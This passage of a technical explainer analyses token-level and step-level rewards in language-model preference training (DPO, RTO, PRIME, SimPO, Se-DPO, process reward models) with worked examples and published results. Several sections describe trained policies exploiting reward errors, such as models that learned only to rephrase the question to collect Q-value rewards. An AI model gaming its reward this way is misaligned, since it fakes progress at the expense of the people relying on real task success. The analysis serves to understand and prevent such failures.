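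However, learned advantages contain errors, and some of them can't be detected from the data. When all compared segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's advantage doesn't change any predicted choice, but it can give a loop a positive total reward. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the result depended, as predicted, on whether the best loop had a positive or negative total.

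Text has no loops, but the same error would act as the flat per-token bonus or penalty described earlier. Comparing responses of different lengths limits this error but may not remove it. DPO avoids the problem because its trained policy is the final model. The problem can arise when a method such as Reinforced Token Optimization uses DPO's token rewards to train another policy.

For complete responses to the same prompt, judging by regret and judging by collected reward predict the same choices, because both responses start from the same state and neither has any future value left at the end. Ordinary preference data for language models therefore can't show which way people judge, but comparisons of unfinished responses could. In the Canberra example, people who judge by collected reward would choose the opening "Certainly" over "Possibly" 50% of the time under the end-only reward and 31%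 under the caution reward. People who judge by regret, using the KL-regularised advantages in the last column of the table, would choose it 57% of the time under both. So if people judge by regret, even comparisons of unfinished responses would reveal only advantages, which shaping doesn't change.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns the regret model into a training method, CPL. For a policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy, the optimal advantage of an action is α log π\*(a|s). CPL substitutes this into the formula for people's choices and fits the policy without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is the special case in which a whole response counts as one action and both responses answer the same prompt.

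Given unlimited preference data in which people choose according to regret, CPL recovers the policy that is optimal for their actual reward. With finite data, Hejna and colleagues show that many policies can reach the same minimum loss, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. This is a general form of the "Certainly Sydney" problem. They address it by giving the rejected segment less weight, which favours policies that keep the actions in the dataset likely.

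Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on robot control rather than text. They first used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with artificial labels based on regret. With one comparison per segment and direct readings of the robot's state, CPL beat earlier methods on five tasks. With camera images, it roughly matched a method that learned a reward first, and trained 1.6 times as fast. Results with human labels were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 against the reward-learning method's 88.6 on one dataset of a hopping robot, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one of a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labeled the walking data followed preset rules instead of judging by regret.

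### How well implicit rewards generalise

Since the data leaves much of the reward undetermined, the result depends heavily on how the network generalizes to responses it hasn't seen. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which scores a response by applying a linear layer to the network's internal representation of it. Both were trained from the same language model with the same data and loss.

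They first ruled out the popular explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit model judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route.

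Razin and colleagues start their explanation with how one training step affects other responses. If the internal representations stay fixed, an explicit model's score for a new response rises when that response's representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so paraphrases of the chosen response tend to gain score too. Training an implicit model raises the probabilities of the specific tokens in the chosen response. Because probabilities sum to one, this can lower the probability of other words that would have fit in the same place, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can lose reward. For responses one token long, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model does no better than chance on tokens absent from training, while an explicit model can succeed if its representations are well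 organised.

To test this, they trained both explicit and implicit models to favour four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. Both had perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order.

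The table gives average accuracy in larger experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general chat, and RewardMATH contains maths solutions. Changes of wording included paraphrases and translations for the chat models and a different set of responses for the maths models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
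| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The paper's title is broader than these results. Implicit reward models did much worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat were almost ten points better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage. Their accuracy figures are for complete responses, so they test the total reward rather than how it is divided among tokens.

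*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained, 8-billion-parameter Tulu model averaged 55.4 on this test, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training, so the gap could come from the data as well as from the type of reward.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the problem comes from training rather than the log-ratio itself, because training constrains only the log-ratio's total over a response, while developers then use its parts. They keep the log-ratio but train its running average at every point in a response to predict whether the final answer will be correct. A correct final answer counts in favour of every opening that led to it, even one that contains a mistake, because the target is the chance of success from that point on.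 That chance depends on the policy that wrote the training responses, so it differs from V\*.

With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the F1 score for locating errors in maths solutions to 39.1, from 27.8 for a DPO reward and 25.4 for an implicit reward trained only on final correctness. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms. The gain in choosing the best of several complete solutions was much smaller, to 28.1% from 25.1% and 26.3% respectively. We would expect this pattern if ordinary training gets the total reward for a solution roughly right but divides it wrongly among the steps.

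In theory, DPO shouldn't need the extra training. If all the reward comes at the end and DPO reaches its exact optimum, the sum of its token rewards up to any point equals V\* at that point minus V\* at the prompt, so it measures how promising an unfinished response is. The low scores suggest that trained models are far from that optimum on unfamiliar solutions, which in this test also had a different format from the training data. Even exact values would detect errors imperfectly, because a mistake that the policy can easily correct later hardly lowers the value.

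## What changes when DPO's token rewards are reused or reweighted?

Adding a DPO model's token rewards to another reward changes the optimum and makes the DPO model's mistakes part of the new goal. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the total of those rewards at the end of each response. A developer can also change how much each token counts in DPO's own loss. If each weight depends only on the text before the token, the loss still fits the rewards that people's choices imply, but with a KL penalty that varies with that text. Most published weighting methods don't meet this condition.

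### Adding the rewards to another reward

Suppose a developer trains a policy on a reward r and also gives each token w log(π_DPO/π_ref), where π_DPO is a finished DPO model. Over a response, the extra rewards add up to w log(π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This total differs between responses, so it fails the constant-sum condition. The new optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1−w/β) × π_DPO(y|x)^(w/β) × exp(r(x,y)/β).

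This is the optimal policy for r alone when the reference policy is a blend of the old reference and the DPO model. When w equals β, the old reference drops out and the KL penalty penalizes departures from the DPO model instead. When w is larger than β, the blend goes past the DPO model and exaggerates the changes DPO training made.

If the DPO model is exactly optimal for r at the same β, its log-ratio is r/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The extra reward then only multiplies r by 1 + w/β, and raising the KL coefficient from β to β + w restores the original optimum. This correction doesn't work if the DPO model is imperfect. The table uses the three-response example with β = 0.5 and a faulty DPO model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

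| Added reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |
| Exact DPO model, w = 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.362 | 0.053 |
| Exact DPO model, w = 0.5 | 0.681 | 0.306 | 0.012 |
| Faulty DPO model, w = 0.1 | 0.532 | 0.410 | 0.058 |
| Faulty DPO model, w = 0.5 | 0.419 | 0.562 | 0.019 |

When w exceeds 0.29, B has a higher total reward than A, so no choice of KL coefficient makes A rank above B.

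### Reinforced Token Optimization

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of sum in its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). RTO first trains a DPO model on preference data. It then runs PPO with the DPO log-ratio as a reward on every token, the usual KL penalty, and a separate reward model's score on the last token.

Without the separate score, setting w equal to β would make the DPO model the optimum, and PPO could at best reproduce it. Zhong and colleagues say that the score also keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short, which the repeated small errors in learned advantages described earlier could cause.

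The RTO experiments used Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. Automatic judges scored the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. After adjustments for length and style, RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

Two further runs help explain the gain. One moved all of RTO's rewards to the last token, which leaves the optimum unchanged. The other kept the DPO rewards on every token but subtracted their sum at the last one, so each response's total was again the reward model's score and the constant-sum condition was met exactly. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

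| Total reward | All on the last token | DPO rewards on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 19.5%, 16.2% (PPO) | 27.5%, 19.2% |
| Score plus DPO log-ratio | 21.1%, 13.1% | 27.0%, 20.3% (RTO) |

Both runs with rewards on every token did much better than those without, whichever total reward they used. Changing the total while keeping the whole reward on the last token helped on one test and hurt on the other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO rewards work mainly as shaping, and the table supports this. A version with rewards at the end of each sentence fell in between, at 23.8% and 19.0%. The comparison between the PPO baseline and RTO is less clean than it looks, because the baseline used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion. But the two runs in the bottom row differ only in when the rewards arrive.

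The exactly invariant run scored half a point higher than RTO on one test and about a point lower on the other, differences too small to choose between them. So a developer could apparently get nearly all of RTO's benefit without changing the training goal as RTO does.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find the best response. They assume that each token's reward is its log-probability under a strong model. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, a learner that receives only total scores may need A^H samples. If some response has a probability of at least A^−ξ under that model, a learner that receives token rewards needs no more than A^min(ξ+1, H), because it can discard every response whose opening is sufficiently unlikely. For two possible tokens, three positions and ξ = 1, the number falls from eight to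 four. This reduction depends on how the score is divided among the tokens, since the learner couldn't discard any response early if the whole score were placed on the last token. They separately guarantee a near-optimal policy for a version with a linear reward and a deduction for uncertainty, but not for the DPO version they tested.

### Implicit rewards from right and wrong answers

The log-ratio can also be trained on outcomes instead of comparisons. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a network so that β log(π/π_ref) predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. They then use the log-ratio at each step as a process reward, so no one has to label the steps.

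Their justification is an identity. The log-ratios up to a given point sum to

β log E[exp(r(x,y)/β)],

where r(x,y) is the network's own log-ratio for the finished response and the average runs over the ways the reference policy could finish it. The identity holds for any two language models, so it says nothing about whether r is right. It does show what kind of average the partial sum represents. Yuan and colleagues prove that it lies between the mean and the maximum of r over possible endings, approaching the mean when β is large and the maximum when β is small.

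Yuan and colleagues used a small β, 0.05. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, an opening that leads to the right answer 10% of the time has a value of 0.885, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a value of 0.995. The value therefore mostly reflects whether a solution can still reach the right answer. They argue that their reward is more accurate than either of the two extremes because it lies between them, but they prove only that it lies between them.

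Training on right-or-wrong labels adds another constraint. A pairwise loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant that depends only on the prompt cancels. A loss on single responses pushes the log-ratio above zero for every right answer, but the log-ratios for a prompt can't all be positive, because the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities each sum to one. The network therefore can't fit all the labels on an easy prompt where nearly every answer is right.

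The method still worked well for choosing among finished solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then had it pick the best of up to 64 solutions to MATH-500 problems. With less than 1/38 of the training data, it beat their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations and checking their answers. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results further. The networks that were best at judging solutions did not get better at writing them, and only the worst judge did. At an exact optimum, the same network would be both a perfect judge and the optimal policy, so this is another sign that trained log-ratios stay well short of that optimum.

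Choosing among finished solutions doesn't train a policy, so no policy can learn to exploit errors in these rewards. That can happen in PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025). According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), PRIME feeds the per-token rewards directly into the advantage estimates during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that PRIME derives these rewards online from outcome labels alone, so the reward network changes along with the policy.

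In the mixed-optimum formula, the current reward network then takes the place of π_DPO at each update, so the optimum shifts whenever the network changes. If the network converges, the final optimum includes whatever errors the network still has; otherwise, there is no single optimum for training to reach. Errors that vary at random between updates may partly cancel, but a consistent preference for longer solutions, for example, would not.

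*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) moves the reference as well, using the previous version of the policy instead of a fixed π_ref. The paper trains its reward network with a DPO loss. At the exact optimum of that loss, the log-ratio equals r minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, whatever the reference is. A moving reference therefore adds no drift of its own, and the harm again comes from errors in fitting the reward network.

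The same paper reports that PRIME raised a model's scores on two measures of an agent task, from 21.5 to 81.5 and from 47.3 to 91.3. The lower scores come from an untrained model, so most of the rise could come from reinforcement learning on outcomes. The paper also notes that PRIME works only where outcomes are either right or wrong. The correction from the RTO experiment, subtracting each response's implicit total at its last token, would apply to both methods. The added rewards would then sum to zero however often the reward network changes.

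### Weights that depend only on the text so far

Standard DPO counts every token's log-ratio equally. Many variants weight some log-ratios more heavily because a wrong number matters more than a comma. Whether DPO's guarantee still holds depends on what determines the weights.

Let the KL coefficient vary with the state, so that departing from the reference policy costs β(s) at state s. The derivation of DPO's token reward still works with β(s) in place of β:

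β(s) log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

The varying coefficients do not multiply the values, so the intermediate values still cancel along a response, and the weighted log-ratios sum to r(x,y) − V\*(x), as in standard DPO. Multiplying a token's log-ratio by a weight c(s) in DPO's loss is therefore equivalent to penalizing departures from the reference policy at that state with coefficient β c(s).

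In the example about the capital of Australia, suppose the first word keeps a coefficient of 0.5 and the city's coefficient falls to 0.25.

| Answer | Score | Optimum, equal weights | Optimum, half weight on city | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly Canberra" | 1.0 | 0.560 | 0.660 | 0.317 |
| "Possibly Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.273 | −0.083 |
| "Possibly Sydney" | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.055 | −0.483 |
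| "Certainly Sydney" | 0 | 0.076 | 0.012 | −0.683 |

Every weighted log-ratio equals the answer's score minus 0.683, so the loss has recovered people's preferences exactly. The policy now names Sydney about 7% of the time instead of 19%, because the KL penalty for departing from the reference model at the city token is smaller. The reward is still the one that people's choices imply, but the objective is not exactly invariant because it includes the KL penalty, which is the only part the developer has changed.

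The table also shows that the optimal policy can move further from the reference policy on tokens with smaller weights. Halving a token's weight doubles the log-ratio needed for the same reward.

### TDPO adds a term instead of a weight

A quantity that depends only on the preceding text is safe as a weight, but adding it to the score can change the optimum. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TDPO, which keeps all the weights equal but adds β KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the next-token distribution at every position. The sum of these terms differs between responses, so the optimum changes.

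In TDPO's optimum, a token's value depends on what the reference policy would write next, whereas in DPO's it depends on what the optimal policy would write next. In the Canberra example, the reference policy follows "Certainly" with "Sydney" half the time, so TDPO's optimum chooses "Certainly" with a probability of 55%, compared with 64% for DPO. The probability of "Certainly Canberra" is 48% under TDPO and 56% under DPO. TDPO undervalues openings that lead to a high reward only if the trained policy continues them well. When the first token determines the reward, as with A, B and C, the two optima are the same.

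That analysis applies to the first of two versions. The second scales the extra term by α = 0.5 and blocks the part of its gradient that comes from the chosen response, so it no longer follows the derived loss. It was also more accurate on a dialogue dataset, at 67.3% compared with 60.1% for the first version and 59.4% for DPO, and both versions produced more varied responses than DPO. The improvement hasn't carried over reliably. In Zhong's comparison, TDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with length-adjusted scores of 20.1% and 17.4%, but tied with it on Arena-Hard.

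### When a weight depends on the chosen token

Weighting DPO's token rewards can give the loss a different optimum from the objective with the same coefficients. Suppose people like two one-token answers equally, and the reference policy gives each 50%. Let the penalty coefficient be 1.0 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. DPO with these weights stays at 50%, because log-ratios of zero fit the even choices. The objective's optimum is instead 35% for the first answer and 65% for the second. The weighted penalty is no longer smallest at the reference policy, so the policy can push it below zero by choosing the answer with the larger coefficient less often.

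*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that β can vary between tokens. The proof lets β depend on the chosen token as well as the state, but then solves the problem as though β depended on the state alone, so it is sound only when β does depend on the state alone. The paper's own method doesn't meet that condition. GPT-4o grades each finished sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and the combined grade becomes the weight of every token in the sentence, so the weight on the first word depends on how the sentence ends.

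2D-DPO also compares sentences in separate pairs, matching the best in the chosen response with the worst in the rejected response. The paired sentences follow different text, so the values at their starting points do not cancel. Among the sentences selected from the rejected response, the printed loss penalizes the better-graded ones more, although Li and colleagues describe the opposite effect.

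2D-DPO's measured gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, it scored 30.3% against DPO's 29.4% with Qwen2-7B, and 27.0% against 25.9% with Llama-3-8B, with margins of error of about two points. TDPO scored below DPO on both models in this comparison, at 25.9% and 23.4%.

### Dividing by length and dropping tokens

*SimPO* (2024) scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. The paper averages because longer responses tend to have lower total log-probability. If the chosen response is longer, a loss based on the total would force the model to inflate the probability of long text.

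SimPO has no reference model. Adding one that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would change nothing, because it would add the same constant to every response's average log-probability, and the constant would cancel when two responses are compared. SimPO is therefore DPO with a uniform reference and a weight of 1/|y| on each token, where |y| is the response's length. That weight depends on the finished response, so writing one more sentence lowers the weight on every earlier token.

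If SimPO fits people's preferences perfectly, two equally good responses have the same average log-probability per token. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token response has a total probability of 10.7%, while an equally good 20-token response has 1.2%. Under the KL-regularised objective, the odds between two responses with equal scores would be the same as under the reference policy.

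SimPO also subtracts a margin γ from the difference in scores, as shown in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025). With γ = 0.5, the formula gives each of two equally good responses a 38% chance of being chosen over the other. These chances add up to only 76% instead of 100%, so the formula isn't a model of how people choose. The margin forces the responses' scores further apart during training.

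SimPO can still perform well. In Zhong's experiments, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.5%, compared with 17.4% for DPO. In the 2D-DPO experiments with Llama-3-8B, the two methods were nearly level on the same measure, at 31.6% and 31.7%.

Selective Preference Optimization (SePO) gives most tokens a weight of zero. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small DPO model and use its token rewards to rank the tokens in each response. They keep the highest 30% in the chosen response and the lowest 30% in the rejected one, then train a larger model on those tokens with a loss like SimPO's. Because tokens are selected by rank, a token's weight depends on the rewards of the other tokens in the response as well as its own.

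The tokens SePO keeps even depend on which response won. SePO would keep a response's highest-reward tokens if people had chosen it and its lowest-reward tokens if they had rejected it, so no single score r(x,y) describes what SePO fits. 2D-DPO's choice of sentences has the same problem.

SePO nevertheless had the highest Arena-Hard score with all five models tested, reaching 15.5% with the largest, LLaMA2-Chat-13B, compared with 13.5% for DPO and 14.7% for SimPO. It did less well in maths and coding, leading in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the logic of a solution. Keeping more than about half the tokens made little difference with the larger models, so the dropped tokens seem to be mostly uninformative rather than harmful.

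The quality of the small DPO model mattered more. Training on its selections made the smallest model worse when the DPO model had seen less than 40% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 70%.

### Se-DPO and unstable credit

*Se-DPO* updates its token weights throughout training. A small network sets each token's weight from the size of the token's current DPO reward and the reference policy's entropy at that position. The method then rescales the weights to average one within each response.

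The entropy alone would pass the test because it depends only on the preceding text. But the DPO reward depends on the chosen token and the policy being trained, and the rescaling depends on the whole response. Se-DPO therefore does not correspond to any fixed reward with a state-dependent KL penalty. The paper acknowledges that its loss is an approximation, but attributes this to leftover terms at each position that do not cancel even when the coefficients are fixed. Those terms remain because the paper solves each position separately, ignoring the value of what comes next. When that value is included, they cancel for any fixed weights that depend only on the preceding text.

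The paper also gets the direction of the effect backwards. It defines a token's weight as β divided by the KL coefficient at that token, so that a heavier token is freer to depart from the reference. The algebra instead gives the KL coefficient divided by β, so at the optimum a heavier token stays closer to the reference. But a heavier weight also enlarges the token's gradient, so the token may still move further in a single pass through the data, as the paper intends.

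The results are strong on two benchmarks and mixed on the third, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM labelled the training pairs.

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO → Se-DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → Se-DPO | MT-Bench, DPO → Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
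| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% → 34.2% | 23.2% → 28.8% | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 44.4% | 26.4% → 29.6% | 8.0 → 7.9 |

With Llama-3-8B and ArmoRM, average response length on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 1,837 to 2,215. Length doesn't account for the whole gain, since the length-adjusted win rate also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%. The low MT-Bench scores come from reasoning, coding and maths, where the PairRM version scored 4.5, 4.6 and 3.9, compared with above 9 for writing and roleplay. Like SePO, Se-DPO seems to help most with open-ended answers.

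Freezing the weights after about the first 4% of training gave much smaller gains, 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.3% on Arena-Hard in the ArmoRM setting. The paper's explanation is that token rankings shift during training. In ordinary DPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 56% of the tokens ranked in the top fifth early in the run were also there late in the run. In a separate run with Se-DPO's own weights, the overlap was 33.6%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

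The paper reports that the correlation with the final ranking rises from 0.493 to 1.0, and takes this as evidence that credit stabilizes. But the last value compares the final ranking with itself, so it would be 1.0 however unstable the credit was. A longer run, or a second run with different random choices, would show whether the ranking converges. Even a stable ranking would partly reflect the reference policy, and *Se-DPO* treats its way of dividing the score among tokens as a practical convention.

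## When do step-by-step rewards keep the outcome objective?

Step rewards keep the outcome objective if they replace the outcome reward and measure progress, meaning how much each step changes the chance of a correct final answer. The rewards for a response then add up to its outcome minus the chance of success at the start, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Scores for valid steps or promising positions don't add up this way, and training on them can favour solutions that never finish. The guarantee for progress rewards also depends on how training credits each step, and it doesn't cover one well-known method that rewards progress.

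### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, usually a line of the solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores steps, and an outcome reward model scores only finished responses. A step reward is a token-level reward given once per step, so the constant-sum condition applies to it unchanged.

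*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) points out that developers often build a PRM from outcomes alone, without process supervision. They let a policy finish a partial solution many times and count how often it gets the right answer.

PRM scores can also measure different things. Some measure step correctness, or whether the step is valid. Others estimate the chance of eventual success after the step. This is a Q-value, the expected future reward after taking an action in a state. A progress score is the change in that chance from before the step to after it, which is the step's advantage.

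To compare their totals, suppose a policy has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. One response solves it in three steps, which raise the chance to 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Another response writes six valid steps that leave the chance at 0.6, then gives a wrong answer.

| Score for each step | Solves it in three steps | Stalls, then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 6 × 1 + 0 = 6 |
| Chance of success | 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.4 | 6 × 0.6 + 0 = 3.6 |
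| Progress | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.5 |

Only the progress scores favour the response that solves the problem. Their totals differ by 1, as the outcomes do, so with β = 0.5 they multiply the odds of the solved response over the failed one by exp(1/0.5) = 7.4, the same as an outcome reward. Summed chances of success multiply those odds by exp(−1.2/0.5) = 0.09. Averaging the chances would rank the two responses correctly, at 0.8 and 0.51, but correct solutions would still have different averages, so the KL-regularised optimum would still differ from the one under the outcome reward.

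*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where extra time steps keep earning reward even if the predicted chance of success doesn't improve. The paper's solution turns the prediction into a penalty that approaches zero as success becomes certain. This removes the reward for stalling but penalizes every uncertain step. If the penalty were 1 minus the chance of success, ten steps at 0.8 would add up to a penalty of 2, while one step with no chance of success would add only 1. Without a large enough reward for completing the task, the robot would do better to fail quickly.

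### Step correctness in formal proofs

Formal proofs offer the clearest definition of a correct step, because software can check each step. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to write proofs in the Lean language. Lean's checker reports errors in individual commands, called tactics. Every tactic in a completed proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onward score −0.1.

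If training added up these scores, a completed proof of 20 tactics would receive four times the reward of one with five. Kim and Yun avoid this by crediting each tactic only with its own score minus the success rate of the group of attempts, alongside the usual GRPO credit for the whole proof. With this method, average proof length stayed stable. In a separate run, they also credited each tactic with the sum of later scores. With 64 attempts per problem, that model solved 57.5% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 59.2% for their main method. GRPO on outcomes alone solved 57.9%, and tactic scores without an outcome reward solved 56.8%.

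Kim and Yun show that the scores along any one proof can be written as potential differences, but they explicitly claim no guarantee about the optimal policy. They are right not to claim one, because the constant-sum condition requires all proofs of the same theorem to start with the same potential. Their construction sets the last potential to zero and works backwards, so the starting potentials can differ.

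A step can also be valid without being useful. On a 2019 olympiad problem, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation. Lean accepted these substitutions, but the model then called a procedure that couldn't handle the problem. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scores penalize the failed call but not the unproductive steps before it.

### Why any policy's advantage works

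Jia and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that a developer can use the advantage function of any policy μ as the step reward and still have the same best policy. The proof rests on the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let J(π) be the expected outcome reward of policy π, and A^μ(s,a) the advantage of action a when μ writes the rest. The lemma states that

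J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[A^μ(s₁,a₁) + A^μ(s₂,a₂) + … + A^μ(s_T,a_T)],

where the average runs over responses that π writes. The right-hand side is the expected total if μ's advantages are the rewards. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximises this total also maximises J(π).

For text, the lemma follows from the same cancellation as in DPO's token rewards, except that V\* is replaced by V^μ, the value when μ continues the response. The advantages along a response add up to r(x,y) − V^μ(x), and V^μ(x) depends only on the prompt. This holds for each response, not just on average, so advantages meet the constant-sum condition when they replace the outcome reward. The guarantee therefore extends to the KL-regularised optimum, although Jia and colleagues' theorem has no KL penalty.

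Adding the advantages to the outcome reward with a weight α makes the total (1 + α)r(x,y) − αV^μ(x). The reward-maximising policies stay the same, but the KL-regularised optimum moves as if β had been divided by 1 + α.

The choice of μ affects only how informative the rewards are. If μ never solves the problem from any unfinished state, V^μ stays at zero and the whole reward arrives with the final answer. If μ always succeeds from any unfinished state, V^μ stays at 1 until the end, and a wrong final answer loses 1. Both choices preserve the optimum, but in both cases the rewards give no information about the earlier steps.

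Theorem 6 also covers estimated advantages. The possible loss grows with the estimation error, the number of steps, and how rarely the estimation data contain steps the policy might take. Small errors in the same direction can add up over a long response, as with any token-level reward.

A developer can prevent this build-up by training one network to estimate V^μ and rewarding each step with the change in that estimate, using the true outcome in place of the final estimate. As in RUDDER, the step rewards then add up to the exact total even if the network's predictions are poor.

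### How Q-values can lose a third of the reward

Theorem 7 shows that Q-values lack this guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a two-step task. In the first step, the policy goes left or right and earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The best policy goes left and earns 1.

The Q-values come from a policy μ that goes left but makes the worse second choice on both sides. Under μ, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2. The table shows the rewards for a trained policy that makes the better second choice.

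| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3 of the achievable reward. Going right earns 1/2 at the first step, and the Q-value of the second step counts that 1/2 again. The advantage of the second step is only 1/6 because it subtracts the 1/2 already earned. In this example, μ's value at the start is zero, so the advantages add up to the true reward.

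Both paths have the same length, so the error comes from μ's poor second choices. With Q-values from the best policy, the left path would earn 1 + 1 = 2 and the right path 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which ranks them correctly. But a better μ would still reward stalling. A policy that can always solve the problem has a success chance of 1 after every restatement of the question, so each restatement earns the maximum reward. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report that training on Q-values from strong policies produced models that only rephrased the question.

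Jia and colleagues say that using Q-values as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their objection applies when training sums the values over a response. Q-values are still a sound way to choose among next steps from the same state, because there they differ from advantages only by a constant.

### How much do step labels add to outcome data?

Process labels are expensive, so Jia and colleagues also asked whether they reduce the amount of data that learning needs. They found that if the data cover the relevant states and actions, learning from outcomes alone requires more data by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

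The method fits a reward for each step so that the step rewards along every recorded response add up to its known total, then gives the completed data to an algorithm that expects step rewards. A large positive error on one step can be offset by a large negative error on another, leaving the total correct. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors cannot go undetected if many different paths pass through the same states, because some paths that contain one error will continue without the other, and their totals will be wrong. For a fixed level of coverage, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data required by at most eight.

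Coverage measures how much more often a new policy might take an action in a given state than the policy that produced the data. Suppose the data-producing policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the state records only the step number. Each action then appears at each step in half of the data, so the ratio is at most 2. But any given sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million responses, so a guarantee that depended on coverage of whole sequences would need far more data.

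In the token MDP, however, a state contains all the tokens so far. The last state and action together are the whole response, so the ratio is again about a million. When Jia and colleagues extend their result to DPO, they acknowledge that coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories for language models. They suggest that the improvement is more useful in robotics, where different paths can reach the same state. For text, their theorem gives little reason to expect that a realistic amount of outcome data will be enough.

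The theorem applies only to previously collected data, so it doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues' proof that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples needed by a learner that chooses what to try next. In the theorem, process supervision also reveals only the separate parts of a total that outcome supervision reveals as a sum. But human labels of step correctness usually contain information that isn't in the outcome, such as whether an argument that reaches the right answer is invalid.

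### Progress under a separate prover

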